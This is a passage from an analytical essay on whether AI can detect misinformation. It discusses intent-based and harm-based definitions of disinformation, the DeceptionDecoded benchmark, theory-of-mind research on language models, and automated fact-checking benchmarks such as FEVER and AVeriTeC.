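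Other disinformation may work on gut feelings. Harris suggests that videos of people shaking uncontrollably, supposedly after a vaccination, can make viewers reluctant to get vaccinated without convincing them of anything. Similarly, some visitors to the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon cannot bring themselves to step onto it, despite excellent evidence that it is safe. On this view, even accurate content can be disinformation. For example, a nativist politician might keep repeating correct figures for crimes by immigrants so that voters associate immigrants with crime.

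Harris's definition would require software to work out why someone posted the crime figures. A criminologist could post the same figures for a good reason, and if neither post misleads anyone, the two differ only in purpose. But accurate figures that mislead nobody are not misinformation in the ordinary sense, and a platform would struggle to justify removing them on a guess about motive. Harris also admits that it is hard to say when a mental association, as opposed to a belief, is wrong.

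The Flight 17 stories pose a more practical problem, because a fact-checker who takes them one at a time can refute each without noticing that they contradict one another. Those contradictions are the best evidence of what the campaign was for. Harris warns that the refutations may even help the campaign by reminding people how much false information is around.

### The same words from different people

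*Information hazards as activity and content* places intention in the activity of spreading information and not in the content itself. This helps to explain how the status of a post can change as it travels. Suppose a satirical website publishes the headline "Council to fine residents who wave at cyclists," and other people repeat it word for word:

| Who posts it | Purpose | What most of their readers believe | Misinformation? | Disinformation? |
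|---|---|---|---|---|
| The satirical website | To amuse | It is a joke | No | No |
| A page that crops out the website's name | To earn advertising money | The council plans fines | Yes | Yes |
| A worried resident | To warn the neighbors | The council plans fines | Yes | No |
| A rival politician's aide, who knows it is false | To win votes | The council plans fines | Yes | Yes |
| A fact-checker, in an article about the rumor | To correct it | The rumor is false | No | No |

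A detector could fill in the "misinformation" column from the readers' beliefs alone. It needs the posters' purposes only to distinguish the resident from the aide and the page. So the second half of premise 1 is mostly wrong about misinformation.

Intention still matters because readers decide what a post means partly by working out what the writer was trying to do, as Grice's theory of implicature predicts. The satirical website's regular readers, for example, don't take it literally because they recognize that the writers are joking. A detector therefore has to estimate what intention readers will attribute to the poster, which may differ from the real one. This still takes a theory of mind, but the detector can use public evidence, namely the website's name, the layout, the tone and the account's earlier posts, without finding out what the poster privately thought.

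The real intention matters if the task is to tell satire from a hoax, because a satirist expects readers to see through the story, while a hoaxer hopes they won't. A story meant to deceive is a hoax even if it fools nobody. Deliberate falsehood is not enough to identify a hoax, since Hayward (2021) points out in *Conceptualizing Disinformation* that nobody would usefully describe stories about Santa Claus as a disinformation campaign. In practice, a program can often rely on a list of known satirical websites, but the list doesn't help once someone has cropped out the site's name. PoliticsHome reports that a lot of misinformation is humor that has lost its context, including private jokes that spread beyond a group chat. Once that happens, readers need a correction whether or not the original author was joking.

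The definitions give different results when a sincere believer shares a fabricated story. Under the intention definition, only the fabricator's post is disinformation, while under the harm definition, both posts may be. Harris allows content to remain disinformation because of who created it, even if true believers do most of the spreading. A detector that only has to find misleading posts can treat the two posts alike.

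Real footage with a false date or place is simpler. The *Culture & Society* page of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, lists an old video of Dubai airport that people shared as footage of recent attacks on Riyadh's airport. To catch this, a detector has to find an earlier copy of the video or recognize the building. A note saying that the video is old and shows Dubai would be correct whether the poster invented the caption or copied it in a hurry. The poster's intent would matter if the platform were considering suspending the account.

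The hardest case is a post that its author can later pass off as a joke. For example, someone might write "You can vote by text this year!" and add a laughing face. Friends find it funny, but a few strangers believe it and stay home on election day. The laughing face makes it nearly impossible to prove that the author wanted to keep people from voting, and even a human moderator with plenty of time might do no better than a program at judging the motive. The platform can still attach the correct voting procedure to the post. It could also ban false voting instructions regardless of motive.

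This last option limits Lange and Lechterman's rule that punishment needs intent. They accept that severe enough harm may justify some measures against a source without proof of guilt, but think that punishing someone with a good excuse may be entirely unjustified. The exception covers removing the post about voting by text, but not publicly naming its author as a propagandist.

*Information hazards as activity and content* describes a conflict between a duty to act against false information and a duty of diligence before calling anyone's conduct intentional. A platform can meet both duties by correcting false posts quickly and taking more time before it accuses anyone of intent. But corrections that ignore intent also have drawbacks. In 2021 Facebook automatically labeled every post that mentioned vaccines with a link to official sources. Lange and Lechterman point out that this avoided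 difficult judgments but also cast doubt on posts that contained nothing questionable.

### Judging behavior and harm instead

Platforms often avoid the question of motive by looking at how accounts behave. Facebook popularized the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for groups of accounts that work together while misleading people about who is behind them. Investigators look for signs such as stolen profile photos, shared technical infrastructure and dozens of seemingly unrelated accounts posting the same text within minutes. They still have to infer an intention to deceive people about identity, but that leaves better evidence than a private belief about vaccines does. The method can catch a fake network even if everything it posts is true, but it misses a liar who posts alone under a real name.

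*Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024), from the European Digital Media Observatory, found that the dominant definitions in the EU treat disinformation as false or misleading information that could harm society and is spread intentionally. The main duties in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, depend much less on individual motives. The largest platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks from their services, including risks to elections and public health. They must consider whether people are deliberately manipulating the service, for example with fake or automated accounts, but they can do this without deciding what each user meant by each post.

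Legal scholars Appelman, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) go further in *Truth, intention and harm*, arguing that focusing on falsehood and intention creates legal risks and uncertainties and that regulators should consider potential harm instead, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Article Series on the Governance of Desinformation*. *Addressing Misinformation and Disinformation* (2026), a short law book, also identifies avoiding or relieving harm as a central legal concern.

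Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. For *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, Full Fact analyzed 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that people in Britain had seen tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. It judged that 94 of them created a substantively false or misleading understanding, which it called a "broad disinformation effect," and that the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. "Disinformation" here refers to what readers come to believe, not to why anyone posted the item.

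Full Fact then asked which items could have specific consequences, such as vigilante violence, damage to health or losses to fraud. It judged that 46 items had substantive potential for such consequences and 66 had little or none. These are forecasts for a selected sample, so they do not measure how much harm AI fakes have caused in Britain. But they suggest that a platform with few moderators could reasonably leave many false posts until last.

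The method comes from Peter Cunliffe-Jones, a researcher at the University of Westminster who founded the fact-checking organization Africa Check. According to CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims*, its three core questions are whether the claim would give people who believed it a substantively false understanding, whether enough people believe it to bring about the consequence in question, and whether those people have the capacity and motivation to act on it. A vigilante attack may take only one believer, while a business boycott may take thousands.

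None of these questions is about the poster's intention, although the tools built on the method record who made a claim and where it spread. But two of the three are about readers' minds, and the last concerns their motives as well as their beliefs. A harm test therefore needs more theory of mind about the audience, though none about the poster. People find this difficult too. Researchers who studied a 2024 trial of the method at three fact-checking organizations reported that it was hard to apply consistently.

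### DeceptionDecoded

Some researchers have nevertheless tried to measure whether AI can detect a poster's intention. Nobody has a reliable record of what real propagandists were thinking, so Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through Deception*, used invented intentions instead. Their benchmark, DeceptionDecoded, contains 12,000 pairs of images and captions, each made to carry out a stated intention.

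The researchers began with 2,000 real news photographs with captions and the trustworthy articles they came from. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play a news creator and write down which area of society the creator wanted to influence, such as public health, and a plan for doing so. The model then wrote three new captions for each item: one subtly misleading, one significantly misleading and one honest paraphrase. An image generator produced three altered pictures in the same way.

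In one example, a photograph shows local people laying flowers at the edge of the Flight 17 crash site. The subtle version of the caption describes them as "seemingly indifferent" to the wreckage, and the significant version says they are celebrating.

Wu and colleagues gave 14 models the image, the caption and the original article, and set three tasks. The models had to decide whether the creator had intentionally distorted the item to mislead readers, say whether the distortion was in the image or the text, and choose up to three areas of intended influence from a list of eight. On the first task, when the instructions told them to look for inconsistencies, six of the models performed as follows:

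| Model | Subtle captions caught | Significant captions caught | Subtle images caught | Significant images caught | Honest captions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.5% | 94.6% | 56.9% | 74.5% | 22.0% |
| o4-mini | 72.4% | 94.0% | 46.3% | 66.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 70.2% | 93.3% | 51.7% | 69.3% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 93.0% | 53.3% | 73.9% | 7.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.4% | 90.2% | 50.3% | 71.1% | 9.7% |
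| GPT-4o mini | 18.8% | 45.9% | 21.3% | 35.8% | 4.3% |

The strong models caught at least 90 percent of the captions with significant distortions but far fewer of the subtle ones, and they did worse on images. All 14 models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so today's best systems would probably score higher. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best on subtle distortions, but it also flagged more than a fifth of the honest captions. When three graduate students checked a sample of 240 items, they disagreed on 36, of which 32 were subtle distortions. For instance, they could not agree whether it was misleading to caption a photograph of wolves in Yellowstone with a warning about a "dangerous wolf pack" near popular hiking trails.

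The models relied heavily on the article. GPT-4o caught 70 percent of subtle captions when given everything, including the article, but only 22 percent when given just the image and caption, which is usually all a social media user sees. A hint that the news came from reputable outlets also lowered its detection rate for all misleading items from 71 percent to 29 percent.

These scores are hard to interpret as a measure of reading intentions because every misleading item in the benchmark came from a simulated creator who wanted to mislead, and every honest item from one who did not. With no honest mistakes in the set, a model could get a perfect score on the first task by comparing the caption with the article, without considering the creator. The students' main check had the same limit, because it tested whether a changed item could mislead readers, not whether anyone had meant it to. To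 test for intention, the benchmark would need pairs like the aide and the worried resident, in which the same misleading words come from a liar and from someone who believes them.

The third task comes closer because models must identify what the creator wanted. The best models reached F1 scores of 75 percent on captions and 55 percent on images. But one of the eight options, "psychological and emotional manipulation," was a correct answer for about 94 percent of the misleading items, so a model could score some points by always choosing it. The models also had to leave the answer blank for any item they had judged honest, so distortions they missed in the first task lowered their scores here.

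GPT-4o generated the intentions attributed to propagandists. In a separate check, the students found that about 93 percent of a sample of misleading captions and 86 percent of the images matched the stated aim. This shows that the simulation was consistent, but not that real propagandists think the same way. Training on 6,000 items from the benchmark raised the F1 of a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 45 to 69 percent on a separate collection of real political and entertainment news. The training labels only marked items as misleading or not, so the gain is evidence that the model learned to spot misleading content, not that it learned to identify intentions.

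## Whether language models can reason about what people believe

According to premise 2, working out what readers will believe, and sometimes what the author wanted, requires a theory of mind. On the weaker reading, a system only has to give correct answers about what people will believe and why they post, by any method. The stronger reading is that it must represent people's minds, using a model in which their beliefs and goals explain what they do.

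Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, make a similar distinction. When people watch someone act, they infer a mental state behind the action. A machine could match only people's inferences, or it could also match the computation that produces them. Researchers who say that a model "has" theory of mind often don't specify which they mean. Hu and colleagues compare this with the mirror test, which an animal passes if it sees its reflection and touches a mark on its own forehead. An engineer could build a robot that passes without recognizing itself, by making it raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot.

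How a detector reaches its answers does not directly matter to a platform. But the claim is about detecting misinformation in general, and a trick like the robot's works only in situations that resemble the test.

### False-belief tests

The Sally-Anne story is a false-belief test. Another version uses a misleading container, such as a bag full of popcorn labeled "chocolate." Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, so when she reads the label, she believes the bag contains chocolate.

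Both stories test first-order belief, which is a belief about the world. A second-order belief is about what someone else believes. Suppose Sally secretly watches through a window while Anne moves the marble. Sally knows it is in the box, but Anne doesn't know that Sally knows, so Anne will expect her to look in the basket. Readers also need second-order beliefs to recognize that a satirist is joking.

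In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved 93 percent of false-belief tasks, about the level of a nine-year-old, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026). He said that either language models now have a theory of mind, or the standard tests do not measure it properly and psychologists need to rethink them.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed small details of Kosinski's stories and recorded how GPT-3.5 completed a sentence about what Sam believed:

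| Change to the story | What Sam should believe | Probability the model gave to "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chocolate | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Nothing in particular | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her it holds popcorn | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |

In a similar story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 predicted that Mark would still think the cat was in the basket, even though he had moved it himself. Ullman also corrected one result after finding that an accidental double space had changed the model's answer.

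Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a program correctly answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorized the answers, and nobody should say that it has learned to multiply with 99 percent accuracy. He also rejected Kosinski's dilemma, arguing that a test can be valid for people and still prove little about a machine, because whether something understands minds also depends on how it produces its answers.

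Some of the failures, however, may have had little to do with beliefs. To answer the transparent-bag question correctly, a model has to know that people can see through clear plastic. Keller and Eisenmann report in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) that Pi and colleagues found that stating such facts explicitly fixed many of the errors. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people also did worse on the altered stories, though the models did even worse.

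Hu, Ullman and colleagues conclude that the tests can overstate or understate a model's ability. A model may correctly predict that Anne will look for her fork in the kitchen, but only because forks are usually in kitchens. A company can also train its next model on published failures, which corrects those answers without improving the method behind them. But harder tests require other skills, such as physical reasoning, and a model may fail because it lacks them. Written stories can also imply things they don't state. If a story mentions that Sam can't taste what is in the bag, readers may assume that the writer had a reason to mention it and conclude that Sam has to rely on the label.

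Later scores varied widely with the test. For the version of his study published in 2024, Kosinski had an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write forty new tasks. GPT-4 solved 75 percent, about the level of a six-year-old. Other researchers found that GPT-4 did better than adults on sixth-order inferences, about what one person thinks another thinks a third thinks, and so on. But on computer-generated stories selected for difficulty, the newer GPT-4o got 9 percent right, and Llama-3.1-70B got none. Larger models seem to do better. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study of 41 open models in which the larger ones were more sensitive to what characters knew. All the models named here are well behind the best systems of late 2026.

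### Games against an opponent

In these stories, the model judges characters from the outside. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, 2026) instead had models play two strategy games and compared 2,099 runs with the play of 251 people. "Mentalization" means using theory of mind.

In the first game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect, and the employee does best by predicting the employer's choice. People and models played the employee for 150 rounds. The employer was an algorithm that tracked each player's choices and estimated what the player expected it to do. GPT-5 scored an average of 0.533 on a scale from 0 to 1, statistically indistinguishable from the human average of 0.545. GPT-4.1 averaged only 0.371, but it averaged 0.556 when the prompt told it to predict the employer's choice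 before each move.

That prompt also raised the earnings of Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though Gemini's predictions were right less often than a coin toss would be, so higher earnings don't always show that a model is better at inferring what others think. Perhaps the prompt mainly got Gemini to vary its moves, since the groups that switched more often tended to earn more.

The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three algorithms that reasoned at increasing depth. The researchers renamed the moves with arbitrary letters so that the models couldn't rely on patterns learned from text about the real game. GPT-5 beat the human average against all three opponents. As the opponents' reasoning deepened, GPT-5 did better, people did slightly worse, and DeepSeek's chat model did much worse.

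GPT-5 had some advantages over people, since it saw a record of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while they had no record and three seconds per move. The researchers couldn't look inside the model, so they inferred its strategy from its choices. In the first game, those choices best fit a strategy of anticipating how the opponent will react to one's own moves, which requires second-order belief. This is good evidence for the weaker reading of premise 2, at least when the other mind is an algorithm with two or three possible moves.

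### What happens inside the models

Researchers can examine open models directly. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a small open model. They studied its 1,920 attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another.

In one of their stories, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives away before the owner moves it to Juniper Lane. In a matching story, she sees the move. Other pairs differed in which street was the right answer, or in both respects. The researchers ran the model on both stories of a pair, copied one head's output from the first run into the second, and measured how far the answer shifted:

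s = [f\*(c) − f\*(t)] − [f(c) − f(t)]

Here t is the correct answer to the second story, and c is the answer that the copied output should favor if the head carries the relevant information. The model's score for an answer is f before the swap and f\* after it. A large positive s means this head helps determine the answer.

One group of attention heads in the middle layers responded to whether Alice's belief still matched reality. A mostly separate group in later layers retrieved the answer. When both things changed at once, the sum of the two separate patterns predicted the combined pattern with a correlation of 0.98.

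The researchers then tested versions of the story that involve no mind. In one, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves, and the model is asked where the truck is in the photograph. In another, a short Python program copies a list and then changes the original, so the copy keeps the old value. The model used much the same heads for these versions as for the belief stories. The heads' scores in the belief stories correlated at 0.76 with their scores for photographs and 0.90 with their scores for code. The researchers also took the signal for "out of date" from the photograph stories and added it to the heads during belief stories. This changed the model's answers about as much as adding the signal from the belief stories did.

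An earlier account explains how a model retrieves the right belief. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave Llama-3-70B and two other models stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. They describe what the models do as a "lookback," which works rather like a cloakroom ticket:

1. The model tags each character, container and drink by its order of appearance.
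2. It stores the tags for a character and a container alongside the drink that goes with them.
3. When a question names that character and container, the model puts copies of their tags at the end of the text.
4. The copies match the stored tags, which leads the model to the drink's tag and then to its name.

If the story says that one character can see the other, a further tag adds the second character's actions to the first character's beliefs.

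To test this, the researchers took a story whose answer was "coffee" and inserted the model's internal state from a story whose answer was "tea." When they did this in the middle layers, the model answered "beer," which was wrong for both stories. Beer had the same position in the first story as tea had in the second, so the inserted state must have contained a position rather than a word. In later layers, the same swap produced "tea," because the model had already looked up the drink at that position.

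The two accounts fit together. Sahin and colleagues suggest that their divergence signal determines whether the model uses the old value or the current one, and that a lookback then retrieves that value. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* also found shared machinery, with belief and reality using the same slot. The model separates them by how it routes information, and it reuses the slot for beliefs about beliefs.

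People may differ from language models in having specialized machinery for thinking about minds. The right temporoparietal junction, a region of the human brain, responds more when people think about false beliefs than about false photographs, and many researchers take this as evidence of such machinery.

If the stronger reading of premise 2 requires machinery specifically for minds, these findings count against it, because a model can answer questions about Alice's belief with parts it also uses for photographs and code. They do not count against the weaker reading, because whatever parts the model uses, it still has to keep Alice's outdated belief separate from the truck's real location and attribute that belief to Alice rather than the owner. Premise 2 therefore remains a fair description of what a detector must get right, but it gives no reason to think engineers must build a special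 faculty for it.

The evidence for this is narrow. Sahin and colleagues used two models and three simple story templates, and they don't rule out that some circuits are specific to beliefs. They tested only whether a model can track an outdated belief. Because photographs and Python lists have no motives, the results don't show how models work out why someone posted something.

### From short stories to real audiences

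A false-belief story describes exactly who saw what, but a social media post doesn't include information about what its readers already believe, and those beliefs differ from reader to reader.

In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) tested whether language models could predict the answers of 1,571 people in three surveys, two in the United States and one in South Korea. They gave the models, which included GPT-5.1, a profile of each person's background, attitudes and social circle, and asked them to answer as that person would, for instance when rating the claim that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. Averaged across models, the predicted beliefs correlated with the real ones at 0.24 for health claims, 0.29 for climate claims and 0.32 for Korean political claims.

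Those figures are low partly because the profiles contained little information about what people would believe. Even a statistical model fitted to the respondents' own answers explained only about 7 percent of the variation in health beliefs, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.26. The language models therefore predicted health beliefs about as well as the profiles allowed.

The models' mistakes were systematic, though. The simulated people were far too predictable. The same profiles explained about 83 percent of the variation in their health beliefs. Their willingness to share a health claim was also too closely tied to whether they believed it. The correlation between the two was 0.93 in the simulation but 0.61 among the real respondents, who may also share a claim because it is funny or to signal loyalty. People's social circles had little effect on the models' answers, although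 they helped predict the real ones.

A detector only needs to predict whether a post is likely to mislead many readers, not how each one will react. Models may be better at this than at predicting individuals. In *Belief-Sim*, Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models survey-based profiles of what different demographic groups believe. The models' predictions of which groups would fall for misinformation reached up to 92 percent alignment with the data. That is the best result, not the typical one, and the method requires surveying the groups first. A platform can also ask people directly, as X does when users rate notes on posts.

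Both studies asked who would fall for misinformation, not what readers would infer from a true but misleading post.

### Adding beliefs and motives to a detector

If premise 2 matters in practice, a detector that reasons explicitly about readers' beliefs or authors' intentions should do better than one that doesn't. Researchers have been building such detectors for several years. *Why Misinformation is Created?* (2024) added features for intent, and *Bridging Cognition and Emotion* (2025) modeled both creators' motives and readers' reactions. Two experiments from 2026 measured the effect of this kind of reasoning.

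The first concerned intent. In *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026) worked with fact-checkers to label 1,600 news articles as credible or as disinformation, and to label the disinformation with up to five aims, such as undermining public institutions or promoting antiscientific views. Before discussing their labels, pairs of annotators agreed on credibility in 85 percent of cases but on the aims in only 65 percent. The researchers then had five language models analyze malicious intent when judging whether a text was disinformation. Across six datasets, this beat competing methods by an average of 9 percent in English, and by more in other languages.

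This is a real gain, but it may not come from insight into authors' minds. The researchers define an aim as a pattern that recurs across disinformation articles, so a model can often recognize it from an article's subject, such as NATO portrayed as an aggressor. A simple method based on word counts beat most of the large language models at naming all of an article's aims. Credible articles have no malicious aims by definition, much as every misleading item in DeceptionDecoded had a creator who meant to mislead. The models may have benefited mainly from a checklist of common propaganda themes.

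The second experiment put an explicit reader into the detector. Madhyastha (2026), in *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility*, calculates how strongly a reader will believe a claim with a version of Bayes' rule:

belief(w | u) ∝ S(u | w) × P(w)

Here u is the claim and w is whether it is true or false. S is how likely a speaker is to make the claim in each case, and P is what the reader believed beforehand, which depends partly on trust in the source. k sets how deeply the reader reasons about the speaker. At k = 0 the reader takes the claim at face value, at k = 1 the reader asks why someone would say it, and at k = 2 the reader asks what the speaker wants people to believe.

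Madhyastha tested this on 5,000 claims from fact-checking websites and measured AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random true claim above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5. The reader model scored 0.840, below the 0.879 of a baseline that used only surface features such as wording and source. Adding the reader model to the baseline left AUC at 0.879 but raised F1 from 0.439 to 0.517.

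In a second set of 5,000 claims, from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, thinking about the speaker made almost no difference overall. Most were plain assertions, but it made a large difference for the 427 that reported what someone had said or believed. For those 427, the average gap between the simulated reader's belief and the truth was 0.450 at k = 0, 0.510 at k = 1 and 0.340 at k = 2. A reader who gave every claim a fifty-fifty chance of being true would have scored 0.5, better than the k = 1 reader. If a senator claims that scientists reject climate change, the k = 1 reader treats the senator's statement as weak evidence, while the k = 2 reader considers what the senator stands to gain.

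Madhyastha also built a version in which a language model supplied some of the reader's judgments. On 50 PolitiFact claims, this raised AUC from 0.695 to 0.868. Both versions used k = 1, so deeper reasoning about the speaker can't explain the gain. The language model's background knowledge probably explains much of it. When the model simulated what a reader would remember on seeing a claim, its output included more falsehoods if the claim was false.

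A cleaner test would give one model the same posts and evidence twice, once with an instruction to work out what readers will believe and once without, and score it on posts that are accurate but misleading. Neither experiment did this. Madhyastha's labels record whether a claim is true, and Modzelewski and colleagues' labels group false and misleading articles together.

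## Whether judging truth in general takes general intelligence

After a detector infers what readers will conclude from a post, it must still determine whether that conclusion is false. Premise 3 is that this takes open-ended knowledge and reasoning. A stronger version of the premise is that the problem is AI-complete, meaning that only general AI could fully solve it.

### The AI-complete argument

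A post can assert anything. Suppose a checker labeled every post "true" or "false" and never made a mistake. Anyone could use it to answer questions. To find out whether a bridge can carry a 40-ton truck, an engineer would submit the post "This bridge can carry a 40-ton truck" and read the label. Numerical questions take several posts. To find the population of a city with fewer than a million inhabitants, someone could submit "More than 500,000 people live in this city," then try 250,000 or 750,000 depending on the label, and keep halving the range. A question with N possible answers takes at most log₂ N posts, rounded up, so 20 posts would be enough to find the exact population.

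The checker could therefore answer any factual question whose possible answers someone can list. It could guide decisions in medicine or engineering, for example, by identifying which of two drugs works better or which of two designs will fail. The argument resembles a proof of NP-completeness, but it is informal because general AI has no exact definition.

The argument also sets a standard that no person could meet. Labeling every post correctly would take far more than human intelligence, and some posts are about facts that nobody can yet know. The imaginary checker has only two labels, but a real fact-checker can also answer "not enough evidence." A program with that option doesn't have to solve a hard question just because someone has posted about it.

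Abstaining only partly solves the problem, since a program that always answered "not enough evidence" would never mislabel a post but would be useless. A detector should be judged by how many posts it can settle and how often it settles them correctly. The human-level standard is more reasonable than perfection, since a careful fact-checker also leaves many questions open. But fact-checkers can choose claims they expect to settle, while a detector for the general case has to take whatever users post.

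### Checking one post, step by step

Claim verification means finding evidence about a claim and deciding whether it supports or refutes the claim. Most programs do this in stages. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the task with a claim the American politician Morgan Griffith made in November 2020. Suppose a user builds a post around it: "Proud of our energy workers! The USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. So why more rules?"

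The program first has to find a claim that evidence could settle. The pride is a feeling and the closing question implies an opinion about policy, so only the middle sentence qualifies. Programs can fail even at this step, by mistaking a factual claim for an opinion. *Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation* (Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues, 2026) describes a post that promoted raw vegetable juice as a cure for serious illness. The models tested seem to have read it as a personal story, and did not flag it.

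Next, the program splits the claim into questions. In this example, the questions are how much the country emitted in 2007, when emissions fell, and whether they rose again after 2017. The last question is the hardest to think of, because nothing in the claim suggests it. A program that skipped it would find a drop of about 12 percent between 2007 and 2017 and stop there.

Splitting a claim into parts also keeps evidence for one part from counting as evidence for another. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) tests a claim that Amy Coney Barrett said at her Supreme Court confirmation hearing that she was used to stupid questions because she had seven children. DEFAME, an existing fact-checking program, found that she had held up a blank notepad at the hearing and counted this as support for the quotation. The paper's own program, SkillCheck, gives a language model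 written procedures based on guidelines from the news agency AFP. It checked the quotation separately and found no source for it.

Much goes wrong in the next step, searching for evidence. Akhtar and colleagues report a small test with 20 claims. Searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for 6 claims, questions written by a model found it for 9, and questions written by people found it for 16. A much longer list of queries, some based on the known answers, found it for 19. Complete evidence for nearly every claim was therefore on the web, but finding it depended on knowing what to search for.

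The program also has to weigh what it finds by considering who published each page, when, and exactly what they measured. In the emissions example, the evidence for a later rise is an estimate that carbon dioxide emissions grew by 3.4 percent in 2018, but the figures for 2007 and 2017 cover all greenhouse gases. Models can also misreport a source they have been given. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard for summarizing documents. Four leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI) had their latest systems on it, and the hallucination rates ranged from 6.5 percent for the best of these to 19.2 percent for the worst. A hallucination here is a statement that the document does not support.

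The program chooses one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. The official verdict on Griffith's claim is conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. Another careful person might have chosen "supported," because even if all greenhouse gases had risen by 3.4 percent in 2018, that would have undone only about a quarter of the drop since 2007. The right verdict depends on whether readers take "previous years" to mean the whole decade or just the most recent years, so premise 1 matters even for a plain statement about statistics.

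Finally, the program should abstain if the evidence is too weak, but that threshold is hard to set. Chen and colleagues also tested the claim that 52 percent of Nigerians live in urban areas. SkillCheck found a 2020 speech in which President Buhari gave that figure, and an estimate of 53.5 percent for 2022. It found no official statistics for 2020, so it answered "not enough evidence." DEFAME accepted the near match and answered "supported," which matched the fact-checkers' verdict.

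SkillCheck had treated missing evidence differently in the Barrett case, where it answered "refuted" because it could not find the quotation, and the fact-checkers agreed. Both of the fact-checkers' verdicts are defensible, because a striking remark at a Supreme Court hearing would almost certainly have left a record, while a missing statistic proves very little. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how hearings and statistics offices work, which is the kind of open-ended knowledge described in premise 3.

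### FEVER and the problem of missing counter-evidence

Researchers need collections of labeled claims to measure how well programs judge whether claims are true. The most influential early one was FEVER, which James Thorne and colleagues released in 2018. A program received a short claim, looked for relevant sentences in Wikipedia, and decided whether they supported the claim, refuted it or did not settle it. Akhtar and colleagues point out that FEVER is limited because Wikipedia was its only source of evidence and people wrote its claims specially for the test.

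In 2019 Tal Schuster and colleagues found a more serious flaw. Models could often guess FEVER's verdicts from the wording of the claim, without seeing any evidence. People had often written the false claims by negating true sentences, so a phrase like "did not" suggested that a claim was false. *Machine learning can’t flag false news, new studies show* (Uchill, 2019) summarized Schuster's work that year as showing that machines were very good at detecting machine-generated text but could not tell whether stories were true.

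The same problem has turned up in a newer test. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared nine systems on four collections of claims. One collection, ClimateCheck, contains climate claims from social media. The best model on ClimateCheck saw only the claims and got 61.8 percent right. It beat systems that looked up scientific papers, including the two best entries from the 2025 AVeriTeC contest. The researchers attribute this to an unusually close link between ClimateCheck's wording and its labels, and to poor evidence that misled the other systems. A high score therefore doesn't show that a program has judged whether anything is true.

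Max Glockner and colleagues raised a different objection in 2022. Fact-checking programs usually refute a claim by finding a page that contradicts it, but when a falsehood is new, there may be no such page yet. Some test collections obscured this difficulty because they included evidence that would not have been available when the claim first spread.

Human fact-checkers can often get around the problem by tracing a claim to its source. Suppose a post says that a new study proves a vaccine doesn't work in children. No web page may deny this, but a fact-checker can find the study and see that it tested only adults. Fact-checkers can also phone people. In the newest AVeriTeC test set, they had consulted experts on 30 percent of the claims. A program that can only search the web can't do this, however intelligent it is.

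### Results from 2025 and 2026

AVeriTeC was designed to avoid these flaws. It contains real claims from 50 fact-checking organizations, and its evidence comes from web pages that already existed when each claim was made. For the 2025 contest, Akhtar and colleagues prepared 1,000 new claims from 2024. They required every system to run on a single graphics processor and average no more than a minute per claim. The winning team, CTU AIC, scored 33.17 percent.

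That score is stricter than ordinary accuracy because a system earned a point only if its verdict was correct and its evidence covered more than half of the facts in the reference evidence. This can be unfair, since different pages may contain enough evidence to judge the same claim. When people rated a sample of the systems' evidence, they judged almost 80 percent of it mostly or very relevant, even though about 18 percent covered none of the reference evidence.

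The systems in the contest failed most clearly at abstaining. None scored above 0.1 out of 1 on claims whose correct label was "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence." The human raters also judged claims using the evidence the systems had found. When the raters thought that evidence was insufficient, the systems agreed only 24 percent of the time and answered "refuted" 41 percent of the time. Since 72 percent of the claims in the test set were false, a system could gain points by calling doubtful claims false, but this would work badly on a platform where most posts are not false.

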